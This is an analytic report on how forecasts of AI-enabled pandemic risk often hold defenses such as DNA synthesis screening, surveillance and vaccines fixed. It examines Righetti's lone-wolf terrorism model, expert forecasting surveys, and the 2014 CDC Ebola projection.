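# Static-defense assumptions in forecasts of AI-enabled pandemic risk

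## What does it mean for a forecast to hold defenses fixed?

Forecasts of AI-enabled pandemic risk estimate how likely a person or group is to start a pandemic on purpose with help from AI, and how many people would die. Concern has grown as AI systems have become better at biology. In 2025, several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

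Some forecasts assume that attackers will have the AI of several years from now but face today's defenses. This is the static-defense assumption. Tests of a model show what it can do, but the harm that might follow also depends on defenses such as companies that check orders for synthetic DNA, laboratories that notice unusual infections, vaccine makers, and hospitals. These defenses change over time, as AI does, so holding them fixed can make projected harm too high or, if they are getting worse, too low.

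### Pandemic risk as a product

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic (Righetti, 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*), so analysts can't estimate a rate from past cases. Instead, they break the risk into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard risk-management formula, which multiplies three numbers: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for cyberattacks and biological misuse.

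For a pandemic it helps to split the middle number in two, because making a pathogen and having it spread are separate hurdles with separate defenses around them:

Expected annual deaths = N × S × E × D

Here N is the number of attempts per year, S is the chance that an attempt ends in the release of a working pathogen, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths from that epidemic. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

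Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone makes an attempt every two years on average (N = 0.5), one attempt in ten succeeds, and one release in five spreads. The average number of epidemics per year is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, which at such low values is nearly equal to the yearly chance of an epidemic, about 1%. If an epidemic kills one million people, expected annual deaths are 10,000. This is a long-run average. In about 99 years out of 100 nobody dies this way, and in the remaining year a million people do.

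Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. A vaccine program that halves deaths reduces the total as much as a police force that halves the number of attempts.

### Which defense acts on which factor

| Defense | What it is | Where it mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI safeguards | Steps by AI developers to keep their models from helping attackers, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and restricting access | S, the chance that an attempt succeeds |
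| Synthesis screening | Checks by sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA on each order and each customer | S |
| Surveillance | Testing and reporting that reveal an outbreak. Metagenomic surveillance sequences all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to find pathogens nobody was looking for | Spread: E, and the number of infections within D |
| Non-pharmaceutical interventions | Isolation, masks, closures, cleaner indoor air and other measures that slow spread without drugs or vaccines | Spread, as above |
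| Medical countermeasures | Vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests | D, the number of deaths |

The two defenses at the top work before a release. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe DNA synthesis as the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule, which makes it a natural place for a check. The other defenses act mainly after a release. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* groups the defenses similarly, into delaying the misuse of biotechnology, detecting threats reliably, and preventing nearly all infections. Bengio and colleagues sort them by function: screening helps a society resist a shock; early detection, contact tracing and quarantine help it absorb one; and stockpiles of vaccines and drugs help it recover. They also warn that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against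 AI-related risks.

The mapping is only approximate. Good safeguards might discourage some people from trying, which would lower N. A vaccine that blocks infection both slows spread and prevents deaths, and a quick diagnostic test makes isolation far more useful.

Unlike the other defenses, surveillance reduces harm indirectly, by letting the response start sooner. The value of an earlier start depends on how quickly infections double. If they double every week, a response that starts three weeks sooner faces one eighth as many infections. If they double every three days, it faces 1/128 as many. Earlier detection matters because public health systems often identify threats only after spread has begun, according to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard.

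Deaths may not fall by the same factor. If the measures that follow are too weak to stop growth, the epidemic may reach about the same size, only three weeks later. That delay could still save many lives if a vaccine is on its way. The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. If infections doubled every week, 100 days of unchecked spread would multiply them about 20,000-fold, unless the pathogen began to run out of people to infect first. Other measures would therefore have to limit the outbreak until a vaccine arrived, even if it arrived on time.

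### A mismatch of dates

A forecaster makes the static-defense assumption by projecting an increase in attackers' abilities while leaving defenses at today's level or a past one. Let H(a, d) be expected annual deaths when attackers have the abilities of year a and defenses are those of year d. An estimate of present risk, H(2026, 2026), uses today's defenses but does not make the assumption, because the dates match. A 2030 forecast that updates both attackers' abilities and defenses is H(2030, 2030), while one that makes the static-defense assumption is H(2030, 2026).

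The mismatch may be unintentional and may affect only part of the product. An analyst might account for a screening law that takes effect in 2028 but still base D on the death tolls of earlier pandemics, which reflect the vaccines and hospitals available at the time.

"The defenses of 2026" should mean the tools and institutions of 2026, not the share of attacks they stop. If screening stops 30% of attempts by today's attackers, the same screening may stop fewer attempts by attackers with better AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI-assisted design is already putting growing strain on screening. An analyst who carries the 30% forward therefore favors the defenders, even though the forecast appears to give them no progress.

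A forecast that holds defenses fixed assumes that the response to an outbreak will not improve, which is a weaker assumption than that nobody responds. In a static-defense forecast for 2030, health agencies still isolate patients, trace contacts and order vaccines, but no faster or better than they would today. Righetti's estimate of the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, for instance, already allows for quarantines. The relevant objection to such a forecast is therefore that people would respond better than they can now, not merely that they would respond.

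An all-things-considered forecast is a probability that already accounts for whatever changes the forecaster expects, including changes in defenses. Someone who lowers the forecast because vaccines will be faster by 2030 may be counting the faster vaccines twice.

A conditional forecast lies between these. It gives the probability of an event if some stated condition holds. For its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) reached several stated capabilities, and fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, developers adopted safeguards and governments made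 synthesis screening mandatory. These numbers are compatible, but anyone who quotes 1.5% as "the forecast" leaves out the condition it depends on. That condition, as stated, concerns what the models can do and does not hold defenses fixed, so a respondent could still have expected some progress in vaccines or surveillance by 2028.

The word "baseline" also causes some confusion. Murray and colleagues use it for the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which leaves open what the defenses are. Other analysts produce a no-new-measures baseline, which estimates the harm if nobody adopts further safeguards. They must hold defenses fixed in this estimate so that they can compare it with one in which defenses improve, and so show what further safeguards would be worth. The no-new-measures figure becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a prediction.

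### The inflation ratio

The inflation ratio (not a standard term) measures how much the assumption raises a forecast. It is projected harm with defenses fixed, divided by projected harm with defenses changing as expected. In the notation above, with a target year of 2030, it is H(2030, 2026) / H(2030, 2030), where the denominator uses the defenses that the forecaster expects for 2030. A ratio of 2 means that the static-defense forecast is twice as high as it would be if it included the expected changes in defenses.

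The earlier case of a 1% yearly chance of one million deaths can serve as a projection for 2030 with defenses held fixed. Expected annual deaths are then 10,000. If two defenses improve by 2030, and each would remove 30% of the harm by itself, the first reduces expected annual deaths to 7,000. The second removes 30% of those, leaving 4,900. The inflation ratio is 10,000 / 4,900, or about 2.

The two reductions combine to less than 60% because the second defense can only act on what got past the first. Experts whom Righetti interviewed compared layered defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. The toy case assumes that the holes are unrelated. If both defenses stopped exactly the same attacks, the second would add nothing and the ratio would be 1.4. If they stopped entirely different attacks, they would prevent 60% of the harm and the ratio would be 2.5. Estimating their combined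 effect therefore requires some idea of how much they overlap, as well as how well each works separately.

The ratio also depends on which harm the forecaster reports. Suppose that better screening takes 30% off the chance of an epidemic while faster vaccines take 30% off the deaths. The yearly chance falls from 1% to 0.7%, and the death toll from 1,000,000 to 700,000. Measured in expected deaths, the inflation ratio is still about 2. Measured in the yearly chance alone it is 1.4, because the vaccines do not enter. (They would enter if the forecaster counted only epidemics above a certain number of deaths, since better vaccines would keep some outbreaks below the line.)

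"Changing as expected" has to include the chance that nothing changes. Governments announce programs that they later cut, and a technology that works in trials may go unused. If there is an even chance that both improvements in the toy case arrive or that neither does, expected deaths are the average of 4,900 and 10,000, which is 7,450, and the ratio drops to about 1.3.

The inflation ratio can also drop below 1, because defenses can weaken. Surveillance programs can lose their funding, stockpiles can expire, and fewer people may accept vaccines. If such changes raised expected deaths in the toy case from 10,000 to 12,500, the ratio would be 0.8, and a forecaster who held defenses fixed would have understated the harm. Whether the assumption is pessimistic or optimistic is therefore an empirical question.

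### Why attackers' abilities are a separate question

Much of the public argument about AI and pandemics concerns uplift, which is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The evidence on uplift is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 LLMs did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. They also describe a 2026 study in which novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Better laboratory skill also may not raise overall risk proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents expected that if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

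A person can take any view of this evidence and still either make or avoid the static-defense assumption. The inflation ratio has the same future attackers in its numerator and denominator, so in the simplest case their abilities cancel. Someone who doubts that AI helps much might put the yearly chance in the toy case at 0.1%, which gives 1,000 expected deaths with fixed defenses and 490 with improving ones. Someone more alarmed might say 5%, which gives 50,000 and 24,500. Their estimates of the danger differ fiftyfold, but the ratio is about 2 in both cases. A ratio above 1 therefore does not mean that defenders are winning. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may extend it. Even if that is true, defenses could still improve enough to make a static forecast too high.

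The cancellation is exact only if defenses remove the same share of harm for every type of attacker, which is doubtful. Suppose better screening removed 30% of the harm caused by novices and 5% of the harm caused by trained specialists. The inflation ratio for screening would be about 1.4 if novices accounted for nearly all of the future risk, and about 1.05 if specialists did. An analyst would then need to judge whom AI helps most before estimating the ratio.

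## Where do published risk estimates hold defenses fixed?

The research organization GovAI published Righetti's model in 2025. It has a separate number for each step from a would-be attacker to a death toll, so readers can see which numbers change when AI improves and which stay the same.

The model covers only what Righetti calls lone wolf epidemic terrorism. In the model, a lone wolf is an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organization or a state, and an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests reading its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

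### The six factors

Righetti starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. The next factor, laboratory success, is the share of them who could make a virus in a working laboratory. Operational success is the share of those people who would also overcome real-world obstacles, including synthesis screening and the police. The remaining factors are how often such people try, the chance that a release "takes off" into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. In the notation used earlier, N is the number of people times attempts per person, S is the product of the two success rates, and E and D are the last two factors.

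The first four factors have separate values for three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM fields, and a much larger group with neither.

Righetti then considers a scenario called "AI Lab & Ops Coach", in which AI passes two tests. In a randomized trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months. It also helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. A second scenario adds AI that helps discover more dangerous viruses.

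| Factor | Baseline | AI Lab & Ops Coach | With virus discovery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PhDs / STEM graduates / others) | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | No change | No change |
| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Operational success | 67% / 26% / 26% | No change | No change |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
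| Chance of take-off | 20% | No change | 30% |
| Deaths if it takes off | 2.5 million | No change | 10 million |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| **Expected annual deaths** | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

The first AI scenario differs from the baseline only in laboratory success and willingness to try. AI raises laboratory success in all three groups. Righetti also doubles the rate at which the two less-trained groups make attempts, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI had improved their chances. The number of people capable of carrying out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newcomers belong to groups that rarely try.

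The mix of attackers changes too. By the central values in the table, the share of successful releases by people with PhDs falls from about three quarters at the baseline to about a fifth in the AI scenario. Defenses that mainly stop amateurs would therefore matter more in that scenario than they do now.

Operational success, the chance of take-off and the number of deaths all stay at their baseline values. Nearly every defense other than AI safeguards acts on one of these, so in this calculation only attackers gain from AI.

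Righetti states openly that the scenario gives the risk "before any additional safety mitigations are implemented". It is a no-new-measures baseline, meant to help decision-makers assess the value of such mitigations. Righetti also notes that operational success could change if better screening became mandatory and widespread, and lists safeguards that AI developers may already be able to use.

The scenario arguably puts one defense, AI models' refusal to answer risky questions, below its 2025 level. Participants in the trial that defines the laboratory threshold use AI models that don't refuse such questions, and Righetti uses the trial's result in the risk model without adjusting it. The 11% success rate for STEM graduates therefore fits an attacker with an unrestricted AI model better than a customer of a company that blocks such requests.

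The later AI crosses the thresholds, the more out of date the other defenses in the estimate would be. Righetti sets the trial in the first quarter of 2026 but gives no year for the scenario. The static-defense assumption would hardly matter if AI crossed the thresholds in 2026, because defenses from 2025 would be nearly current. If it crossed them in 2032, the same estimate of 14,000 would rest on seven-year-old defenses.

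Righetti also tests how the results respond to changes in individual factors, including two that describe the attackers. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if laboratory success among STEM graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their rate of attempts rises to one per million. Making both changes pushes the figure above 100,000. Halving both the chance of take-off and the number of deaths would cut the 14,000 to about 3,500. Readers can try such changes in a public calculator that the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built for the project.

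### What the operational figure contains

Righetti's model assumes that real-world obstacles stop about a third of people with PhDs and about three quarters of amateurs. The results label the row for operational success "% would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which, taken literally, would mean that the authorities stop 67% of people with PhDs and only 26% of amateurs. Elsewhere, however, the report gives almost the same numbers (65%, 26% and 26%) as success rates. The arithmetic fits that reading, since about 22,000 of the roughly 33,000 people with PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory, or two thirds, remain after this step.

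The value for amateurs also varies within the report, from 26% in the detailed tables to 33% in the summary and 50% after an upward adjustment described in the text. Using 50% would raise the yearly chance in the AI scenario, calculated as the product of the central values, from about 1.1% to about 2%. Changing this one uncertain input has as large an effect as many plausible improvements in defenses would.

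The scenario with an "Ops Coach" leaves operational success unchanged because, as Righetti explains in a footnote, two effects roughly cancel. At the baseline, the few STEM graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually able or determined, so they are also more likely than average to handle everything else. When AI helps many more people through the laboratory stage, the typical person who gets that far is less exceptional, which lowers operational success, but AI's help with planning raises it again.

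So AI's help with operations adds nothing to the total. If that help outweighed the drop in average ability, the scenario would understate what attackers can do, which would offset some of the overstatement from fixed defenses. The footnote gives no numbers for either effect, so it is hard to say which is larger.

The evidence behind this factor is mostly historical. Righetti draws partly on a database of terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents succeeded. Other comparisons include assassination plots and high-value thefts. The people in these cases faced the police and suppliers of their own time. Righetti adjusts the rates by judgment, and it is unclear exactly which year's defenses the result represents.

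### Take-off and deaths

Righetti gets the 20% chance of take-off by multiplying three rough guesses: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely enough. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up.

Only the 80% depends much on public health. It implies that quarantines, other countermeasures and luck together stop one outbreak in five when the virus is capable of causing an epidemic. Righetti reports that some people think governments may be able to keep outbreaks from going global, as with Ebola, while others cite COVID-19 as a sign of how hard containment is. A response good enough to stop half of such outbreaks would cut the 80% to 50%, and the total risk by more than a third. Better surveillance or isolation would not change the other two guesses, which depend on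 the state of virology.

Righetti bases the estimate of deaths on natural epidemics. One of the main sources, a study by Marani and colleagues, covers epidemics since 1600 and implies an average of 2.2 million deaths per year of an epidemic. A later analysis uses only modern data and trims the most extreme outcomes, lowering the average to 1.5 million. A third source, on 20th-century influenza pandemics, implies about 20 million deaths per pandemic. Righetti settles on a range from 100,000 to 10 million, with an average of about 2.5 million.

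This part of the model thus fixes defenses at a kind of historical average, which includes the real responses of the time. But much of the record since 1600 covers centuries with almost no vaccines and no antibiotics. To the extent that those centuries influence the estimate, the estimate reflects weaker medicine than the world has today, even without considering how medicine may change by 2030.

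Still, 2.5 million deaths is a fairly low figure. Righetti puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at 20 million over three years, eight times as many, despite modern hospitals and, from the second year, vaccines. Anyone who thinks faster vaccines should sharply lower Righetti's figure has to explain why the starting point should be so far below COVID-19's toll. The choice of starting point may affect the estimate as much as any later improvement in defenses.

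### Why the totals do not multiply out

The table's expected annual deaths don't match its other figures. Multiplying a yearly chance of 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000, but the table gives 14,000. For the baseline, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, nearly twice the published 2,000.

The published totals come from a simulation that draws a random value for each factor from a range Righetti sets, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline totals are medians, whereas the 2.5 million appears to be a mean. If deaths follow the skewed distribution that Righetti describes, with 90% of cases between 100,000 and 10 million, the median epidemic kills only about one million people. Using one million instead of 2.5 million removes most of the gap.

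Expected annual deaths, meaning the long-run average, would be higher than the published medians because a few simulated runs with enormous death tolls pull the average up. The 90% range for the first AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A defense that worked mainly against the largest epidemics, such as a vaccine that arrives after several months, could remove a large share of the average while leaving the median almost unchanged. Two analysts using the same model and vaccine could therefore report quite different inflation ratios if one used medians and the other used averages.

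### The deadlier scenario and the eleven reviewers

The second AI scenario raises the chance of take-off to 30% and average deaths to 10 million. Expected annual deaths rise to 52,000, with a 90% range from 4,000 to 985,000. The chance of take-off and average deaths also depend on defenses, but Righetti raises them because the virus is more dangerous, not because the response is worse. Righetti does not explicitly allow for the possibility that a much deadlier outbreak would prompt a stronger response than the average past epidemic did.

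Eleven people reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Six were subject-matter experts and five were superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The group's median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% at the baseline to 0.6% in the first AI scenario, and expected annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts put the increase in deaths at only 5,000 to 7,000. In the second scenario their median was 68,000, above Righetti's figure.

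The reviewers' agreement is weaker support for the model than it looks. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so they were partly agreeing with that draft. Their individual answers also varied widely, and some of their ranges did not overlap.

The survey asked for "all things considered" estimates, but used the phrase more narrowly than this report does. Reviewers could depart from the model's output if they thought it had missed something, but they were still answering a question about a scenario without additional mitigations.

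Some reviewers seem to have considered changes in defenses anyway. One argued for a lower baseline partly because biosecurity and law enforcement practices were evolving. Another wrote, about the second scenario, that with a known genetic sequence "the path to a vaccine could be even faster than before". A third doubted that a COVID-like virus in 2028 could kill 2.5 times as many people as COVID-19 did, since the response would be similar. This last argument also holds the response fixed, but at its 2020 level rather than at a historical average. The reviewers' medians therefore mix different assumptions about defenses, and readers can't use the published numbers to separate the effects of those assumptions.

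### Forecasts that leave defenses to the forecaster

Other estimates come from asking people directly for a probability, without modeling the steps that could lead to a pandemic. Each person's estimate then depends on the defenses they expect.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is an early example, but it ended a month before ChatGPT's release and is now mainly of historical interest. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialized in biological risk. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from natural or engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%. The median among seven biorisk experts was 1.01%, more than 80 times higher. The tournament recruited some of its experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so they may have been more worried than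 the field as a whole.

These were all-things-considered forecasts. Williams notes as a limitation that participants had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt. Two forecasters might agree about the danger from attackers and disagree about future vaccines, or the other way round, and readers could not tell which from their final numbers.

The forecasters' written arguments give some idea of what they assumed. For natural pathogens, many teams began with the historical rate of outbreaks that kill more than 1% of the population. Projecting that rate forward gave a roughly 20% to 24% chance of such an outbreak by 2100. This is a static-defense estimate, since it assumes future medicine will be like past medicine. The median forecasts were lower, and most forecasters expected technology to provide more ways of fighting disease. They were less hopeful about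 engineered pathogens, and several thought dangerous ones would be easier to create than to defend against.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents newer forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The question covers every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so these numbers are not estimates of pandemic risk and are not comparable with Righetti's.

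The LEAP forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress, but not on the state of defenses. Forecasters could expect defenses to improve, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In their written reasoning, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The fivefold difference between the slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts by 2050 therefore combines how much AI helps attackers, the dangers of AI acting on its own, and how well defenders keep up.

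The same panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Many panelists therefore do not expect AI safeguards to stay as they are. In an unconditional, all-things-considered forecast, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, though forecasters thought mostly of infrastructure failures and cyberattacks.

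A recent model of biological misuse from Anterola and colleagues splits an attack into stages, so help from AI at an early stage raises the chance of the whole attack. The model gives no values for how often attacks happen or how many people they harm, so it doesn't forecast an expected number of deaths. An analyst using it could still hold defenses fixed, because each stage's probability depends on the barriers at that stage, and updating the probabilities for better AI means deciding whether to update the barriers too. Anterola and colleagues warn that automation could turn some physical barriers into problems of information, which AI can help with more readily. An analyst who adopts that warning without also asking how the barriers might improve would be making the static-defense assumption at each stage affected.

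| Estimate | What it gives | How it treats defenses | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% yearly chance of a lone wolf epidemic | Present and past defenses, present attackers | Estimate of present risk |
| Righetti, AI scenarios | 1.05% and 1.3% | Fixed, with AI models that do not refuse | Static; a no-new-measures baseline |
| Righetti's reviewers, first AI scenario | 0.6% | Fixed in the question, but some reviewers considered improvements | Mostly static |
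| 2022 tournament (Williams) | 0.012% (superforecasters) and 1.01% (biorisk experts) for extinction from pathogens by 2100 | Each forecaster's own expectations | All-things-considered |
| LEAP panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1% (slow AI progress) and 5% (rapid) for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | Each forecaster's own expectations | Conditional on AI progress |
| Anterola and colleagues | No total | Left to whoever fills in the numbers | Framework, not a forecast |

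The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on LLM-enabled biorisk is also conditional, but it names specific safeguards. Narrative scenarios such as *AI 2027* do not fit the table because they follow one imagined course of events.

Only Righetti's scenarios let a reader calculate an inflation ratio directly, by changing the defensive factors and keeping the assumptions about attackers fixed. Adjusting the tournament or LEAP figures the same way would risk counting better defenses twice, since many of the forecasters had already allowed for them.

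## Why do analysts hold defenses fixed, and how did earlier forecasts that did so turn out?

Righetti holds defenses fixed to help decision-makers estimate the value of new safeguards. A forecast that already assumes better synthesis screening is little help to a legislator deciding whether to vote for that screening.

This argument justifies leaving the safeguard under study out of the baseline, but not leaving out all the others. In the toy example used earlier, faster vaccines prevent 3,000 of the 10,000 deaths a year in the fixed baseline, but only 2,100 if better screening has already cut that baseline to 7,000. Analysts who use a baseline with no new measures therefore tend to overvalue each measure, unless the measures reinforce each other, as quick tests and isolation do.

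Holding defenses fixed also isolates what AI adds for attackers, because only the attackers differ between H(2026, 2026) and H(2030, 2026). In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000 between the two. If defenses halved the harm in both cases, AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but it would add 6,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. A forecast with fixed defenses is therefore a better guide to how many times AI multiplies the risk than to the number of deaths. It also leaves out whatever AI does for defenders.

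Some analysts hold defenses fixed because they would rather not guess how those defenses will change. The future of screening laws and vaccine programs depends on elections, budgets and events that nobody can foresee. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about outbreaks in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. They regard forecasts more than a few weeks ahead as evaluations of scenarios, because nobody can fully predict the size of a response or how people will change their behavior.

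That is a good reason to give a wide range, but a weaker reason to pick "no change" as the single value, which is also a guess. That guess may be fair for a preparedness program that depends on yearly budgets and could as easily shrink as grow, but it is harder to defend for a technology that has been improving steadily.

The last reason for holding defenses fixed is that readers may respond to a lower forecast by cutting the defenses it assumes. If an analyst lowers a 2030 forecast because vaccines will probably be faster by then, a finance minister may conclude that the problem is under control and cut the program that would have made them faster. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't make the higher number accurate. An analyst can address it by publishing two figures, one with the program and one without.

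### When a baseline becomes a prediction

These reasons hold only if readers remember the condition attached to the number, and they often forget it. Climate researchers have long argued about this in the case of the RCP8.5 scenario, which describes a world with very high greenhouse gas emissions and no climate policy. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of such scenarios, but many later papers and news stories called it "business as usual", which suggests that it was the likely outcome.

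Hausfather and Peters objected in a 2020 commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming rather than 5°C. Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, arguing that total emissions had followed it closely so far and that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Both sides could be right, because a scenario can match 15 years of emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100, after cheap solar power and climate laws have had decades to reduce emissions.

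Something similar happened to two epidemic projections within months, and the original documents for both show what the modelers actually projected.

### Ebola in 2014

In the summer of 2014, leaders of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked its modelers how bad the Ebola epidemic in West Africa could get if nobody did more, and how much extra aid would help. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues answered with a spreadsheet model of the epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

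The model sorts patients into three groups: those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions that include safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. Patients in the first two groups infect fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic shrinks once enough patients are in those groups. In Liberia in late August, about 10% of patients were in treatment units and 8% were under precautions elsewhere. Holding defenses fixed roughly meant keeping those shares constant.

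On that assumption, cases in the two countries would double about every 20 days and reach about 550,000 by January 20, 2015. Meltzer and colleagues believed that official counts missed many patients, so they also multiplied the result by 2.5 to get 1.4 million. They stated that these numbers assumed no additional interventions or changes in community behavior.

CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) lists final counts of 10,678 cases in Liberia and 14,124 in Sierra Leone, or 24,802 together. The uncorrected projection was about 22 times as high, and this ratio understates the overshoot because the final counts include cases from after January 2015. AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* put the overshoot at 65 times, but it compared the corrected projection of 1.4 million with an uncorrected count of about 21,000. That count also appears to include Guinea,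 which the projection did not cover.

Meltzer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the response grew. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or under precautions by late December, the epidemic would be nearly over by January 20. In another scenario, daily cases peaked at 1,335 if the expansion of treatment units began in late September and at 4,178 if it began a month later. If it began in late November, daily cases had passed 10,000 by January 20. The modelers were using a no-new-measures baseline properly, to show how much a faster response would help. They added that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had just announced.

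The projections that assumed a larger response were much more accurate. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, report that the model projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by January 21, 2015, if urgent action began in September, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The upper figures allow for unreported cases. However, Frieden was the CDC's director at the time and already knew which scenario to compare with events.

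### Did the Ebola projection defeat itself?

A self-defeating forecast fails because people act on it. If a projection of 550,000 cases alarms governments into stopping an epidemic, the low final count is not evidence that the projection was wrong about what would have happened without further action.

CDC staff believe this is roughly what happened. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in a later review, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the model. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization told AP that the projection had "galvanized countries". Chowell and colleagues, who criticize the early models, also think dire estimates probably prompted a strong international response.

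The timing in Liberia doesn't fit this account very well. *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia* (Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, fell below 1 on September 24, 2014, two days before the projection's official publication date. Officials had been using the CDC's models since early September, so the projection may have influenced the pledges governments made that month, but most of the help arrived too late to explain the drop. Donors had committed $806 million to Liberia by the end of the year but had paid out only $106 million of it before cases peaked. Stars and Stripes reported that the 11 treatment units the US military built in Liberia treated 28 patients in total, and that nine of the units treated nobody.

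Kirsch and colleagues give much of the credit to Liberians who changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and to a reorganization of the response in August and September. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* gives somewhat more weight to organized measures. In Monrovia, the capital, treatment beds and burial teams were in place before cases declined there. Neither treats the projection as the main cause. The projection may have mattered more in Sierra Leone, where CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) still described a need to scale up isolation and safe burial in January 2015.

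So the projection was only partly self-defeating. The response kept it from coming true, but much of the response in Liberia would probably have happened without the projection. Whatever the cause, defenses did not stay fixed, so the final count can't show whether the projection would have been right if they had.

Other evidence suggests that the projection was too high even so. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, compared the model with case reports from Liberia up to October 31, 2014. The model had projected about 23,000 reported cases by then, but there were 6,525. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials had prevented about 9,100 cases since September 23, which explains a little over half of the gap. Other changes in behavior may account for the rest, or the model may have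 projected cases to grow too fast.

Chowell and colleagues give a reason to doubt the projection. Ebola spreads mainly within households and extended families, so a local outbreak soon runs short of new contacts. In many districts, growth slowed after a few rounds of infection, and in at least one it slowed before any large-scale intervention. A projection with a constant doubling time misses this slowdown, and its error grows with each doubling. The two countries had about 2,900 reported cases at the end of August, so to reach 550,000 by January 20, cases would have to double about seven and a half times, or once every 19 days. A doubling time of 30 days would give fewer than 80,000 cases. Meltzer and colleagues had themselves warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and this one ran for nearly five.

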